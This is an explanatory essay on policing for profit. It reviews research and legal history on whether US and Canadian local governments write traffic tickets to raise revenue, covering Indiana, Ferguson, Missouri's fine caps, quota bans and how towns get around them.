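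Cities don't find out how much property tax they can collect until they have finished their budgets, and it is often less than they planned for. Some lose almost nothing, but Mughan and Singla found losses of up to 48% of planned revenue. A city with a shortfall has to cut spending, use its savings or find the money somewhere else.

A city's ability to fill a budget gap with tickets depends on whether it has its own court, because a city with one keeps a much larger share of the court costs. Some places also offer deferral programmes that let drivers pay a fee, typically around $200, to keep a ticket off their record. According to the Reason Foundation, the city keeps the entire fee.

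Mughan and Singla tested whether losing property tax revenue affected ticketing differently in cities with and without courts. They compared each police agency with itself over time, so permanent differences between cities, such as a busy highway, could not produce the result. Suppose a city with a court writes 100 more tickets after a large loss, and a similar city without a court writes 20 more. A recession that changed driving habits might explain 20 extra tickets in both cities, but it wouldn't easily explain the other 80 in the city with a court. Earlier studies compared only good years with bad ones, so their conclusions depended on the assumption that nothing else about the bad years affected ticketing.

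They found that police wrote more tickets after a loss only where the city kept the revenue, and found little sign of ticketing for money elsewhere. This is the most direct evidence so far that keeping the revenue matters, because it separates a city's need for money from its ability to raise money by writing tickets.

As losses grew in cities that kept the revenue, police also shifted toward ticketing wealthier drivers, who were more likely to pay. This makes sense if the aim is revenue, because an unpaid ticket brings the city no money. White drivers received more tickets, while the number for Black drivers did not change. In Ferguson, Missouri, by contrast, police seeking revenue had targeted Black residents. Mughan and Singla conclude that ending the revenue motive in Indiana might not improve outcomes for Black drivers, and that revenue-driven ticketing there narrows the racial gap by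 adding tickets for white drivers.

Judges responded to the losses too. Indiana judges can suspend the licence of a driver who doesn't pay, which gives drivers a strong reason to pay. When a city's revenue need rose by 1%, its judges suspended licences three days sooner. As far as the study shows, the judges gained nothing personally, but a city that pays for its court can also close it. In *Traffic tickets can be profitable, and fairness isn't the bottom line* (2023), Mughan and Singla argue that this pressure on judges would disappear if the money went to the state.

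The main weakness is that the losses may not have been a surprise. Daniel Garrett, an economist (not the Garrett of the North Carolina study), raised this in *Discussion of "Does Revenue-motivated Policing Alter Who Receives Traffic Citations?"* (2023). Indianapolis lost between 12.3% and 14.7% of its property tax levy to the caps every year from 2019 to 2023, which a finance director could have predicted. For 2023, state officials had forecast a loss of up to $14.7 million, and the actual loss was about $9 million. By Mughan and Singla's measure, the city lost 12% of its levy that year, even though its revenue beat the forecast by about 8% of the levy.

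Garrett admits that this example was "unfairly chosen" and praises the paper. The criticism also casts more doubt on whether the losses were "unplanned" than on the finding about courts. Cities with and without courts face the same tax caps, so an expected loss alone should not lead only the cities with courts to write more tickets. But the criticism leaves open whether the police were reacting to a sudden shortage or to one that had lasted for years.

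Garrett also questioned the assumption that police respond in proportion to the loss. Companies in financial trouble often don't behave that way, and a city might absorb a 5% loss but take drastic action after a 20% loss. An average effect across many cities could hide this difference.

A more serious problem is that Indiana cities choose whether to have a court. Mughan reports that city councils closed eight courts in 2011 and 2012, often because of the cost. The councils that kept theirs may have cared most about fine revenue, and they might also press the police hardest after a bad year. If so, the study's findings apply to cities that want the money and can keep it, and giving a court to a city with no interest in fines might change much less. But this objection weakens the case for sending fines elsewhere only slightly, because a council that wants the money still has little reason to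 press for more tickets if somebody else gets it.

### Cities with and without their own courts

Twenty-seven states allow municipal courts, and 13 of those require cities to have one. Mughan compared 7,609 cities in 43 states, using financial data from 2009 to 2016. Cities with courts collected an average of over $28 per resident in fines and fees, compared with just under $13 in cities without them. Mughan reports that cities with courts raised between 62% and 97% more after accounting for differences in population, police spending, race, crime and other factors.

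The real gap is probably larger than those percentages, which are coefficients from Mughan's model of the logarithm of fine revenue. Reading such coefficients directly as percentages works for small differences but understates large ones. The coefficients, when converted in the usual way, imply that cities with courts raise roughly 85% to 165% more fine revenue than cities without them.

Much of this difference could be redirected money. A city that opens a court keeps fines that would otherwise have gone to the county or state, so its revenue rises even if the police write the same tickets. Mughan acknowledges that the data can't separate this from extra enforcement, and so compares cities by size. By the same direct reading, courts raise fine revenue by 94% to 102% in the smallest quarter of cities, which have fewer than about 7,050 residents, but by only 38% in the largest quarter. Redirected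 money shouldn't depend on a city's size, so the extra revenue in small cities looks more like the result of a deliberate effort to raise money.

Among cities with courts, those that collect more property tax raise less from fines, a relationship that doesn't appear among cities without courts. This is also what one would expect if cities with courts use fines to replace taxes. Mughan calls the result robust, but the relationship shrinks by about half when different years in the same city are compared, and it is then too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The Indiana study offers better evidence on this question because it follows the tickets themselves.

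Opening a court also gives a city ways to raise money besides writing tickets. A council can pass new local rules, and its court can add late fees or charge people for paying in instalments. The city of Carmel, Indiana, faced a lawsuit for passing traffic rules that duplicated state law so that it could keep more of each ticket. Not all of these methods would show up in a count of traffic stops.

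### Where fines matter most

Most American local governments get very little of their money from fines. The Reason Foundation collected audited financial statements for fiscal 2023 and found fine and forfeiture revenue for 7,441 cities and counties. On average, they collected two cents in fines for every dollar of general revenue, which consists mainly of taxes and other money not tied to a particular programme. Only 275, in 25 states, collected more than ten cents.

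These ratios are higher than the share of a budget that comes from fines, because general revenue doesn't include the fines themselves. Thirteen cities had a ratio of 1 or more, so they collected at least as much from fines as from general revenue. Henderson, Louisiana, had a ratio of 1.34, but fines made up 41.6% of its total revenue because it also received grants and other income. There is no agreed definition of excessive reliance on fines, but *What the Great Recession Revealed About Taxation by Citation* cites one suggested threshold of 10% of a city's revenue. A city can exceed that threshold on one measure but not on the other.

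The cities that rely most on fines are mostly small and concentrated in a few states. Louisiana, Georgia, Tennessee, Illinois and Oklahoma have 172 of the 238 cities above the ten-cent line. Many have fewer than 2,700 residents. Mughan's national comparison left out cities with fewer than 2,500 residents, so it missed some of the places where fines matter most. The Reason Foundation's coverage is thin in some states, so a state with few cities on the list may just have few financial statements available.

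Henderson, a Louisiana town of about 1,800 people beside an interstate highway, is an extreme example of a town relying on fines for revenue. In 2013, investigators found that its police officers had been earning a higher hourly wage if they wrote at least two tickets an hour, and the assistant police chief later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The arrangement resembled the old bounty system, except that officers received higher wages instead of a share of the fines. In 2023, the town collected $1.5 million in fines and only $16,182 in property tax. Its mayor had earlier explained that the town didn't have many resources, but by 2023 its general fund held $3.4 million in unassigned savings. Louisiana law also allows the mayor of such a town to serve as the judge in its court. The state's judicial college recommends appointing someone else once court revenue passes 10% of a town's revenue,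 but Henderson has not done so.

A city can also lose opportunities to write tickets for reasons outside its control. Poulan, a Georgia city of about 770 people, collected nearly $895,000 in fines in the year before the state raised the speed limit on its main road from 45 to 55 miles an hour. The city had opposed the change, citing safety, though its attorney acknowledged that speeding tickets were a significant source of revenue. By 2014 fines had fallen to $492,000. The police chief said that residents had complained about neglected neighbourhoods and that he had moved towards community policing. The higher limit probably made that move easier, but the complaints might have led him to make it anyway.

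A large income from fines doesn't prove that a government issues them to raise money. Turner County, Georgia, has fewer than 8,000 residents and collected $5.6 million in fines in fiscal 2023, more than a third of its revenue. It lies on the main interstate to Florida, and its sheriff's office reports between 10,000 and 13,000 traffic violations a year. Sheriff Andy Hester says the patrols began in the 1990s because the highway had a high death rate. If the patrols are still meant for safety, the county would probably write about as many tickets even if the state took the money.

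## Whether revenue-driven ticketing makes roads safer

A county that writes tickets for money may still prevent crashes, because drivers who expect a fine have a reason to slow down whatever the sheriff's motive. Comparing ticket and crash counts across towns is a poor way to test this, because police write more tickets where people drive badly, so the towns with the most tickets also tend to have the most crashes.

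Makowsky and Stratmann (2011), in *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, looked for something that changes how many tickets police write but doesn't otherwise affect how people drive. They again used the Massachusetts referendums on property tax, in which a town has to state how much extra money it wants. A request suggests that the town is short of money and so has a reason to write more tickets, since towns keep half of each speeding fine. If tickets rise around a referendum and crashes fall, the extra tickets probably caused the fall, provided the referendum doesn't affect crashes in some other way.

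In a 2008 draft of the paper, Makowsky and Stratmann followed 338 towns month by month from April 2001 to January 2003. The table shows how their answer depended on the comparison they made.

| What they compared | Change in crashes per 100 extra tickets | Change in injuries per 100 extra tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Different towns | 7.4 more | 1.7 more (could be chance) |
| The same town in different months | 5.5 fewer | 2.7 fewer |
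| Only ticket changes linked to referendums | 14.3 fewer | 5.6 fewer |

The evidence on deaths was inconclusive, partly because an average town had only about one every eight months.

The average town had 37 crashes and wrote 83 tickets a month, so 100 extra tickets would more than double its ticketing. Budget pressure led to far fewer extra tickets than that. By the draft's figures, a town whose voters approved an extra $1 million wrote about five more tickets a month, enough to prevent less than one crash.

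Oddly, a town whose voters refused the same amount wrote only about three more tickets. Makowsky and Stratmann suggest that a large request signals deep financial trouble even if voters grant it. But approved money could also have paid for more police, and the study doesn't control for police budgets. More patrols would lead to more tickets and fewer crashes because the town had more money, not less. The study is therefore better evidence that enforcement prevents crashes than that seeking revenue from fines does.

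The draft also reports that tickets to drivers under 30 prevent about 50 crashes per 100 tickets, over three times the figure for all drivers. The difference looks like an artefact of the method. Each extra $100,000 that voters approved came with 2.1 more tickets, of which 0.6 went to drivers under 30. Dividing the same implied fall of 0.3 crashes by 0.6 instead of 2.1 gives a bigger effect per ticket, even if young drivers respond no more than anyone else. The abstract of the 2011 version no longer includes the claim.

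Luca (2014), in *Do Traffic Tickets Reduce Motor Vehicle Accidents?*, used the jump in Massachusetts tickets during Click It or Ticket, a seat-belt campaign, rather than town budgets, and also found that tickets reduced crashes and non-fatal injuries. The evidence on deaths was limited. The basic result therefore probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to referendums.

### Florida's law against speed traps

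Florida tested the opposite change in 2015, when its legislature passed a law to discourage towns from writing tickets for money. An investigation the year before had found that Waldo, a town of about 1,000 people long known as a speed trap, set ticket quotas for its officers. The law banned traffic agencies from judging officers by the number of tickets they wrote. It also subjected agencies to extra scrutiny if they recovered a notable share of their operating costs from tickets, though it set no firm cap on revenue.

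*Essays in Policing and Recidivism* (Moran 2022), a Duke University doctoral dissertation, compared towns that relied heavily on fines with towns that did not. For each additional percentage point of revenue that a town got from fines in 2012, its police cut speeding tickets by about 1.5% more between 2013 and 2016. A town that got a fifth of its revenue from fines would have cut them by about 30%. State police tickets in the same towns showed no such pattern.

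Crashes then rose more in the towns where tickets fell more. A 10% cut in speeding tickets was associated with about 2% more crashes and 0.7% more injuries. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. At that rate, the average 24% fall in tickets would mean about 5% more crashes, but Moran puts the increase at roughly one percentage point. A separate analysis of individual drivers found a larger effect, with more than 5,000 additional crashes among the roughly 300,000 drivers ticketed for speeding in the year before the law.

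Crashes were also rising statewide, from roughly 700 a day in 2010–2013 to over 1,000 a day in 2015–2019. Comparing towns removes any increase they all shared, but if traffic grew fastest on the highways through speed-trap towns, some of the extra crashes there would have happened anyway.

If the result is right, even towns with a bad reputation were preventing some crashes, though they may still have been writing too many tickets. In the earlier driving example, a government that sets fines too high also prevents harm, but drivers lose more than everyone else gains. Moran warns that crash counts leave out the harm that fines, and the penalties for not paying them, do to drivers.

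### What a ticket does to the driver

*Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Goncalves and Mello, 2025) studies officers who had no financial reason to be strict. Fines from the Florida Highway Patrol's tickets go to the county, so neither the officer nor the patrol gains from a larger fine. The fine rises by $75 once a driver is more than 9 miles an hour over the limit. About a third of the patrol's speeding tickets are for exactly 9 over, and fewer than 1% are for 8 or 10, because many officers write down a lower speed as a favour, though others almost never do.

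A driver's fine depends partly on which officer is on duty. Goncalves and Mello used almost 1.7 million tickets to compare drivers caught by strict and lenient officers in the same county at similar times. A fine about $125 higher reduced the chance of another traffic offence in the next year by 1.6 percentage points, but this effect faded after about a year. The higher fine also reduced the chance of a crash by 0.2 to 0.3 points, though that estimate is less precise. The effects are modest, but they cover only the drivers who paid the fines, not anyone who slowed down at the sight of a patrol car.

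Moran compared tickets with warnings from the same police force and found a much larger difference. Some officers are less lenient when pollen levels are high, so a few drivers get a ticket when they would otherwise have got a warning. Drivers who got a warning were about 3.6 percentage points more likely to crash in the following year, compared with an average risk of about 15%. The estimate is imprecise and depends on the roughly 2% of drivers for whom pollen made the difference, but it suggests that getting a ticket at all may matter more than the size of the fine.

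This could help explain the Massachusetts result. Makowsky and Stratmann found no sign that towns short of money stopped more out-of-town drivers. Officers instead fined drivers they would otherwise have let off with a warning.

The effect of a fine on safety also depends on which driver receives it. Goncalves and Mello found that officers gave higher fines to drivers who were more likely to reoffend, and that these drivers responded least to them. Drivers whose fines were usually reduced responded most, and charging them in full would save almost $2 in crash costs for each extra $1 in fines. A police force that wanted revenue would have a reason to do this, and might improve safety without intending to.

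Pursuing revenue can also make a penalty less effective. Maryland judges can put a driver on probation and suspend some or all of the fine, and the driver owes the suspended amount only after another offence. Moran's abstract reports that judges did this less often when the money would go to a local government with a poor credit rating, and that the drivers affected committed more offences afterwards. However, the chapter's introduction says the opposite about the judges' response, so the finding needs checking.

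### Patrols that follow the money

The Massachusetts towns could issue tickets instead of warnings without taking police away from anywhere else, but a larger government has to decide which towns to patrol. *Fiscal Incentives in Law Enforcement* (Harvey, 2020) examined how fines affected that decision in Saskatchewan, Canada.

From 1999 to 2016, the province paid for and directed traffic enforcement by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police in 119 small towns. The province kept all the fines in towns with fewer than 500 residents in the 1996 census. It kept 25% of the fines in towns with 500 or more, and those towns received the other 75%. The province earned four times as much from a ticket in a town of 490 people as from the same ticket in a town of 510, although the two towns' roads were probably about equally dangerous.

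Harvey found that crashes per resident were about 76% higher just above the line, where the province earned less. In a town of 500, that means about seven crashes a year instead of four. Injuries were 250% higher, or about one a year instead of one every three years. These results agree with the Massachusetts study's finding that enforcement prevents crashes, but they also suggest that the province sent its police to the towns where it earned more.

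Several details support this reading. Before 1999, whoever directed the police kept all the fines on both sides of the line, and there was no gap in crashes. After 1999, officers gave drivers in the towns just below the line about two weeks less to pay, which is hard to explain by differences in driving. One officer said patrols record whether an offence happened inside a town's boundaries because "that's how they know where the money goes."

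The crash estimates are surprisingly large, though, and the main ones depend on 9 towns below the line and 12 above it. Harvey had no data on where patrols went and found no clear difference in traffic stops. She argues that more patrols led drivers to slow down, so police had fewer drivers to stop. That could be true, but the estimate for stops is too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

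The fines also brought in little money. The province collected about $700 a year in fines for every 100 residents in the smaller towns, compared with about $170 in the larger ones. The province's public insurer paid for crashes, which cost about $3,950 more per 100 residents just above the line. If the province moved patrols to make a profit, it lost roughly seven times what it gained. Officials responsible for policing may have cared about fines and ignored the insurer's costs, or something else may have caused part of the gap.

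Even if the money caused the gap between the two groups of towns, the province's roads may not have become safer overall. Crashes may have fallen in the smaller towns, risen in the larger ones, or both.

### Crimes that go unsolved

Time spent on traffic can also leave police less time for other work. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) examined this using clearance rates, the share of crimes for which police charge or otherwise identify a culprit. It covered 5,935 American cities and towns, with data from 2007 and 2012.

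The first comparison was between cities in the same county. For each additional percentage point of revenue that a city got from fines, fees and forfeitures, its clearance rate for violent crime was about 0.2 points lower. A city that got 12% of its revenue from these sources, instead of the average 2%, would solve about two fewer violent crimes in every hundred. The clearance rate for property crime showed no such relationship.

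A second method gave a figure of 6.1 points, about 30 times as large. At that rate, the same city would solve 61 fewer violent crimes in every hundred, which is hard to believe. Goldstein and colleagues had used commuting times to predict fine revenue because they expected people who drive more to get more tickets. But cities with commutes twice as long got only about a quarter of a percentage point more of their revenue from fines. If doubling the commute also lowered the clearance rate by 1.4 points for some other reason, that alone would produce the whole estimate. For example, commuter towns might have fewer witnesses at home during the day. The smaller figure is more credible, though it could still reflect other differences between cities.

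Goldstein and colleagues attribute the result for violent crime to places with no more than 28,010 people. Police forces there average 20 officers, so the officer who writes speeding tickets may also investigate assaults. Larger cities average 248 officers and have specialised detectives. This explanation is plausible, but the within-county estimates for the two groups are nearly the same, at 0.23 points in smaller cities and 0.20 in larger ones. The estimate for larger cities could easily be due to chance because there are far fewer of them. Separate research by Kelly and Kole, cited by the Reason Foundation, found negligible effects on clearance rates in agencies with more than 100 officers, but it studied asset seizures, not tickets.

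Lost time may not be the only cause, because people who resent a town's fines may be less willing to report crimes or act as witnesses. Goldstein and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Hiring more officers would help with the lost time but not with the resentment.

### When the extra tickets help

Writing a ticket instead of a warning takes an officer little extra time, so any safety gain takes little away from other police work. An afternoon of highway patrol takes away more, which matters most in a town with few police and serious crimes to investigate. A speed camera can catch speeding drivers without diverting an officer from other work.

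The effect on safety also depends on the type of offence ticketed. In the Massachusetts data, 39% of tickets were for speeding and 12% for failing to stop, both of which can cause crashes. Another 13% were for not wearing a seat belt, which makes injuries worse but rarely causes a crash. The data left out parking tickets. A city that filled a budget gap with those, or with fines for expired registrations, could raise the same money but prevent hardly any crashes.

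A town's location affects how much of the safety benefit of ticketing occurs on its own roads. Massachusetts towns are small, and 78% of crashes there involved at least one driver from out of town. Only 13% of the drivers police stopped came from another state, so most of those who paid a fine probably lived close enough to use the same roads again. In Turner County, on the interstate to Florida, many drivers may never return. A fine may make them more careful elsewhere, but it makes the county's road safer only if drivers expect the patrols before they get there.

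Extra enforcement should also help most where there was little of it before. Once most drivers on a road have slowed down, another patrol has fewer dangerous drivers to deter. The Florida results suggest that some heavily ticketed towns still had enough dangerous drivers for extra patrols to help. A state that stops its towns from profiting from tickets may therefore have to pay for some traffic patrols itself or accept more crashes.

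## Missouri's limits on fine revenue, before and after Ferguson

Missouri's legislature has been trying since 1995 to stop towns from relying on traffic tickets for revenue. The effort began with Macks Creek, a town of fewer than 500 people on a highway near the Lake of the Ozarks. In the 1990s the town wrote about 2,900 tickets a year and got nearly 75% of its revenue from them, according to the Reason Foundation. The town ticketed a state representative, Delbert Scott, and he wrote a bill in response.

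The resulting Macks Creek Law set a revenue cap, a legal limit on the share of a government's income that may come from fines. A town could keep traffic fines worth up to 45% of its revenue and had to send the rest to the state, which passed the money to schools in the same county. Missouri towns don't run the schools, so they couldn't recover the money by cutting their own school spending, as a North Carolina county can.

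A 45% cap was stricter than it sounds, because a town that cuts its fines also cuts its total revenue. Macks Creek was getting 75% of its revenue from fines, or $3,000 for every $1,000 from other sources. To reach 45%, it would have had to cut that $3,000 to $818. The table shows the same calculation for each later version of the law.

| Year passed | Cap | Most a town could keep in fines per $1,000 of other revenue |
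|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 45% | $818 |
| 2009 | 35% | $538 |
| 2013 | 30% | $429 |
| 2015, most of the state | 20% | $250 |
| 2015, St. Louis County (void since 2017) | 12.5% | $143 |

Macks Creek tried parking tickets instead, which the law didn't count toward the cap. After a state audit exposed this, the mayor resigned and the town laid off its police. It declared bankruptcy in 1998 and ceased to exist as a town in 2012. The auditors had also found mismanagement, so the cap probably wasn't the only cause.

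Other towns faced little risk from the law. It covered only fines from state and federal roads, and nobody had to record which road a ticket came from. Some cities also changed moving violations, such as speeding, into non-moving ones that arguably didn't count. In 2009 the St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported that the state had never collected any excess revenue. Legislators lowered the cap to 35% that year and to 30% in 2013, when they also closed both loopholes and made towns report their percentages.

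### How Ferguson stayed under the cap

Ferguson is a St. Louis suburb of about 21,000 people. In August 2014, one of its police officers killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager. The killing set off protests and a federal investigation. The Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) concluded that the city had shaped its policing around revenue rather than public safety.

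Much of the evidence came from the city's emails. In March 2010 the finance director warned the police chief that "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly before the end of the year", it would be hard to raise collections the following year. He added that the city faced a large sales tax shortfall. The chief replied that he could meet a $1.5 million forecast and was looking at shift schedules that would put more officers on the street. The department soon moved to 12-hour shifts, which tend to make it harder for officers to get to know a neighbourhood. In March 2013 the finance director told the city manager that he had asked the chief for a 10% increase in court fees, and that the chief had "indicated they could try."

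Ferguson officials asked for more tickets and gave money as the reason, whereas statistical studies have to infer a revenue motive from the timing of tickets. Police supervisors posted each officer's ticket count and told officers that the numbers would count towards promotion. Some officers competed to write the most citations in a single stop, and one wrote 14. The city issued nearly 50% more citations in the year to June 2014 than in the year to June 2011, while charges for assault, drunk driving and theft stayed roughly constant.

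Ferguson's municipal court, which was part of the police department and answered to the chief, issued more than 9,000 arrest warrants in 2013, mostly in cases that began with minor violations. One woman parked illegally in 2007 and received a $151 fine plus fees. She missed court dates and payments and spent six days in jail. By December 2014 she had paid $550 and still owed $541.

Money doesn't explain everything the investigators found. Black people made up 67% of Ferguson's population but received 90% of its citations, and the Justice Department attributed the gap partly to intentional discrimination. The Indiana results suggest that a city without racist officers could have put the same pressure on its police to raise money, but with tickets distributed differently.

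Ferguson stayed under Missouri's 30% cap even as it relied more on fines. In fiscal 2010, fines and court fees brought in $1.38 million of the city's $11.07 million in general fund revenue, or about 12.5%. For fiscal 2015, the city expected to collect $3.09 million out of $13.26 million, or 23%. The increase accounted for more than three-quarters of the planned growth in general fund revenue over those five years.

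A cap changes a town's incentives only near the limit. Below it, the town keeps all the money from each extra fine, as it would with no cap. When the finance director wrote his 2010 email, the limit was 35%, so Ferguson could have nearly tripled the share of its revenue that came from fines before having to give any up. Even the 12.5% limit that legislators later chose for St. Louis County would barely have affected the city then.

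The law also left out much of what Ferguson's police and court did, because it capped only traffic fines. In October 2014 the court had about 53,000 traffic cases and 50,000 non-traffic cases pending. The city fined people at least $77 for tall grass, while one nearby city fined them as little as $5. When someone broke both a state law and a city rule, the police nearly always charged them under the city rule so that Ferguson would get the fine.

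Many of Ferguson's neighbours relied on fines even more than it did. *Brief of Respondents* (Schmitt, Sauer and Mayer, 2021), a court filing on behalf of the state, ranked Ferguson 28th in St. Louis County by the share of revenue that came from fines in 2014. Eight of the county's roughly 90 municipalities got more than 30% of their revenue from fines, in breach of the law, and five of those got more than 40%. The state attorney general sued 13 municipalities that December. The Show-Me Institute's *Changes to Macks Creek Law Making Their Way Through Missouri Legislature* called such enforcement "long overdue".

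### Senate Bill 5 and the lawsuit over it

In 2015 the legislature passed Senate Bill 5, which lowered the cap to 20% in most of the state and 12.5% in St. Louis County. The Missouri Senate's *Modifies distribution of traffic fines and court costs collected by municipal courts* (2015) describes much harsher penalties than before. A town that doesn't report its fine revenue, or keeps money above the cap, can no longer hear its own court cases or collect revenue from them. It also loses local sales tax money until it complies. If it has kept excess fines, its residents must vote on whether to dissolve the town. Dissolution requires a 60% majority.

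The law also limited the fine and court costs for a minor traffic violation to a combined $300, and ruled out jail in most such cases. Legislators voted in 2016 to lower that limit to $225, the Associated Press (2016) reported. The same bill counted fines for breaking local ordinances, such as rules on property upkeep, towards the cap on fine revenue. That change should have made it harder for a city to replace speeding tickets with fines for tall grass.

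Twelve St. Louis County municipalities sued, led by Normandy. *The Saga of Senate Bill 5* (Jacobi, 2016) reports their complaint that the law took away revenue without replacing it. In its 2015 budget, Normandy expected $1.41 million of its $4.41 million in total revenue to come from its court. If all the court money counted toward the limit, a 20% cap would have cut it to $750,000 and reduced the city's total revenue by 15%. A 12.5% cap would have reduced total revenue by 22%.

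Wealthier towns were much further below the cap. Chesterfield collected $1.34 million in fines and fees in 2014, about 6% of its budget. Under a 20% cap, it could collect nearly $5 million. A percentage cap therefore restricts towns with few shops and little valuable property to tax the most, and in St. Louis County those towns are often mostly Black. That is a reason to give them other funding, as several of the people Jacobi interviewed argued, but it is a weak reason to let them raise the money from drivers.

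In *City of Normandy v. Greitens* (2017), the Supreme Court of Missouri ruled for the towns on a different ground. Missouri's constitution restricts "special laws", which single out one place when a general law would do. The 12.5% cap applied to counties that had their own charter and more than 950,000 residents, and only St. Louis County qualified. According to the towns, the next largest county would need about 150 years to reach that size. The state had to show a substantial justification for treating one county differently, but it presented no evidence. The court removed the lower cap and left a uniform cap of 20%.

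The court did not hold that 12.5% was too strict, so the legislature could have tried again with better evidence or applied the lower cap to the whole state. Instead, after the court adopted an easier test for special laws in another case in 2019, the state asked judges to lift the injunction. In *City of Normandy v. Kehoe* (2025), the Supreme Court of Missouri refused, largely because it thought a final judgment should stay final.

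### What happened to court revenue

Missouri's municipal courts collected 56% less in fines in fiscal 2020 than in fiscal 2014. Rubinstein (2021), in *Dismantling Policing for Profit*, reports that the total fell from $109.66 million in 2014 to $78.69 million in 2016, $60.53 million in 2018 and $48.38 million in 2020. It is hard to tell how much of this fall the cap caused.

Fine revenue began falling too early for the cap to have directly caused the whole decline. The 20% limit took effect in January 2016 at the earliest, halfway through a fiscal year in which fines were already 28% below their 2014 level. Some towns may have cut back before the cap applied. St. Ann got almost 40% of its general revenue from fines and fees in 2014, and Reason's *Missouri Law Puts a Cap on Municipal Piracy* cites a news report that the new law was affecting the town's highway speed trap before then. But the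 protests and the attorney general's lawsuits could also have led towns to cut back.

The drop was also too large to have come only from St. Louis County, the centre of the scandal. The county's municipalities collected about $45 million in fines and fees in 2013, while fines and fees across the state fell by $68.5 million between 2014 and 2020. Even if the county's towns had stopped collecting altogether, roughly a third of the drop would have had to come from elsewhere. Towns elsewhere faced the 20% cap too, but few American towns get anywhere near that share of their revenue from fines.

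Other changes would have reduced revenue even if police had written as many tickets. Legislators capped each fine, and the state's Supreme Court required judges to consider whether people could pay before jailing them for not paying. Lawsuits led towns such as Jennings to stop jailing poor debtors. Fiscal 2020 also included the first months of the pandemic, when fewer people were driving.

The revenue totals don't show how many tickets the police wrote, or whether towns made up the difference with taxes or cut services. There is also no comparison group, as there was in the Indiana study. The reforms and bad publicity together probably reduced fine revenue a great deal, but the cap itself may account for only a small part of the drop.

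Some towns stayed over the limit. In data from 2018, six Missouri municipalities with at least $100,000 in fines and fees got more than 20% of their operating revenue from them, and two got more than 30%. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Missouri SB 5* quotes the state auditor, Nicole Galloway, complaining in 2017 of "outright refusal to remit excess revenue owed to the state".

### Ways around a cap

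Alabama passed a stricter limit after a scandal of its own. Brookside, a town of 1,253 people, increased its speeding ticket revenue by more than 640% between 2018 and 2020, until tickets supplied half of its $1.2 million budget. In 2020 its police made more misdemeanour arrests than the town had residents. The news site AL.com exposed this in January 2022, and by April the legislature had capped traffic fines at 10% of a town's general operating budget. Revenue above the cap goes to a fund for crime victims and the Fair Trial Tax Fund.

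The law counts only traffic fines, as Missouri's did at first. Maryland's cap is narrower still and covers only speed cameras. Once a town reaches such a limit, it gains little or nothing from another speeding ticket but keeps all the money from a fine for litter or long grass. It then has a reason to move officers to whatever the law leaves out, as Macks Creek did. This could be worse for road safety than the original speed trap, because parking tickets prevent hardly any crashes.

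A town can also lower its percentage by counting more revenue. Texas limits small towns to 30% of revenue from highway traffic fines, and beyond that they keep only $1 per violation. But they can include water and sewer charges in total revenue. Suppose a town collects $400,000 in fines and $600,000 in taxes, so fines make up 40%. If it also counts $400,000 in water and sewer charges, the share drops below 29% and the town can keep every fine. Those charges mostly pay for the services themselves, so the town depends on its fines as much as before.

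Genuine budget growth has a similar effect. Mantua, a Utah town long known as a speed trap, collected about $220,000 in traffic fines in 2014, more than a third of its revenue. In 2024 it collected about $206,800, but this was only 13% of its general fund, well within the 25% cap that Utah had introduced in the meantime. The two percentages use slightly different bases, and inflation had reduced the value of the later sum, but the town seems to have met the limit mainly because its budget grew.

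Towns usually calculate these percentages themselves, so they can choose a method that favors them. Normandy's mayor told Jacobi that fines were 24% of revenue, while the city's budget implied 32%. The mayor explained that the lower figure came after the city had given some of its funds to nonprofits and a women's shelter, but drivers had still paid that money to the city.

Texas has had to rely on such reports, and the Houston Chronicle found in 2022 that only four municipalities had returned excess fines over five years. A traffic lawyer told the paper that self-reporting lets towns avoid the requirement. In Alabama, the Department of Finance told the Reason Foundation that no town had ever sent in money under the 10% cap.

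The Alabama figure could mean that every town obeys the law or that nobody is checking. Utah offers a better test because its state auditor reviews the accounts each year. The auditor found every municipality under the cap in 2023 and 2024, with the highest at about 15%. Missouri requires an official to sign the figures under penalty of perjury, which should also help if somebody compares them with the town's books.

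Rubinstein argues that Missouri should drop its percentage cap and make towns send all their fines to a state education fund. Nobody would then have to calculate what share of a town's revenue comes from fines or decide whether water bills count as revenue, and even a town well below the old limit would no longer have a financial reason to write tickets. Towns could still try to relabel fines as fees. The Reason Foundation prefers caps for now, because most local governments collect very little from fines and a few depend on them to pay for police and courts. That is a fair concern, but a state could ease the transition by replacing the lost money for a few years.

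### Bans on ticket quotas

A more common reform doesn't limit fine revenue but bans police departments from requiring each officer to write a set number of tickets. Edwards and Rushin (2024), in *The Effect of Police Quota Laws*, counted at least 22 states with such bans, and the Reason Foundation counted 25 in 2025.

The bans seem to have done very little. The Reason Foundation describes research on Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee that found slightly more tickets per month, and per traffic stop, after a ban. Police did become a little better at choosing whom to search. Stops in which a search turned up contraband rose from about six per thousand to nine. A statewide average could hide a fall in the few departments that had used strict quotas, but there is no sign of a general drop.

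Most of the laws against quotas are easy to avoid. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 37% of officers said their department had some kind of ticket or arrest quota, and most of those officers described it as an informal expectation. Seven states forbid departments to judge officers on their numbers alone, so departments can still consider those numbers alongside other factors. Eighteen states set no penalty for breaking the ban and give officers no procedure for reporting violations.

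Utah banned ticket quotas in 2018. Three years later, the police chief of Mantua, Utah, said the mayor had fired him for refusing to impose one. By his account, the town had given him unwritten targets of three to five tickets per officer per day and expected tickets to pay for about $110,000 of the department's $195,000 budget. A mayor can also press officers to write tickets without setting a number. In 2014 the mayor of Edmundson, a Missouri town of 800 people, reminded its 11 police officers in a letter that their tickets "will directly affect pay adjustments at budget time."

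Florida's 2015 law reduced speeding tickets. It banned ticket quotas and put extra scrutiny on agencies that relied on ticket money. The scrutiny may have mattered more than the ban, because it targeted the reliance on ticket money that gave towns a reason to set quotas.

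## Speed cameras paid for by fines in Britain and Maryland

A ban on ticket quotas doesn't affect speed cameras, which photograph every driver who exceeds a set speed. Officials decide where to put a camera and what speed triggers it, and after that the number of tickets depends mostly on how people drive. Cameras are a cheap way to raise money because each one can catch hundreds of drivers in a day at little extra cost, while a police officer has to stop them one at a time.

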